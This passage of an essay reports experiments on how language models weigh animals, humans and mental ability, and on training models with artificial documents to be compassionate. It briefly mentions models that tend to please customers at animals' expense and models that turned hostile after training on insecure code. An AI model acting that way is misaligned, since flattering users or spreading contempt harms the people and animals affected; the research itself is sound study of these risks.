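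When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about "the people, animals, and places" on its trips, the scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models also scored higher where the public had argued more about cruelty. They avoided harm in 83% of bookings in the Hawaiian dolphin swim scenario, but in only 1% in the Orlando marine park scenario. This looks more like opinions picked up from people, combined with a tendency to please the customer, than a settled view about lesser minds.

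The best evidence about how models weigh intelligence comes from another experiment by Jotautaitė and colleagues. Seven models had to choose whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. People in earlier research favoured the human regardless of either patient's mental abilities. The models had no preference when the abilities were equal, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. When both patients were human, nearly all the models favoured the more capable one, much more strongly than people did.

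This is uncomfortably close to the rule that Tucker fears. But the questions drew attention to mental ability and gave the models little other information, and the researchers warn that another attribute might have influenced them just as much. In a different test, with two sinking boats, the same models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. That could reflect loyalty to humans or the assumption that humans are cleverer. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

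Neither experiment tested the claim directly by asking a model to choose between a human and a more capable AI. Researchers could do this by replacing the chimpanzee with an AI. If a model favoured the AI, that would show only how it ranked two patients for one dose of medicine, not that it considered farming humans acceptable.

A model's compassion for animals can extend to humans. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked compassion for animals with being a good AI assistant. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, and it also became more compassionate toward humans. They didn't train a model to despise animals, so we don't know from this study whether contempt would spread in the same way. The models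 that turned hostile after learning to write insecure code are some reason to think it might.

The advantage in kindness disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that the kind of later training matters. A model already trained for compassion scored 60.2% on a similar test. Training it to be helpful cut the score to 35.7%, while training it to write code instead gave a score of 65.2%, which was not a significant change. The effect of the good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment survived much more post-training than this, possibly because that team used about a thousand times as much artificial text.
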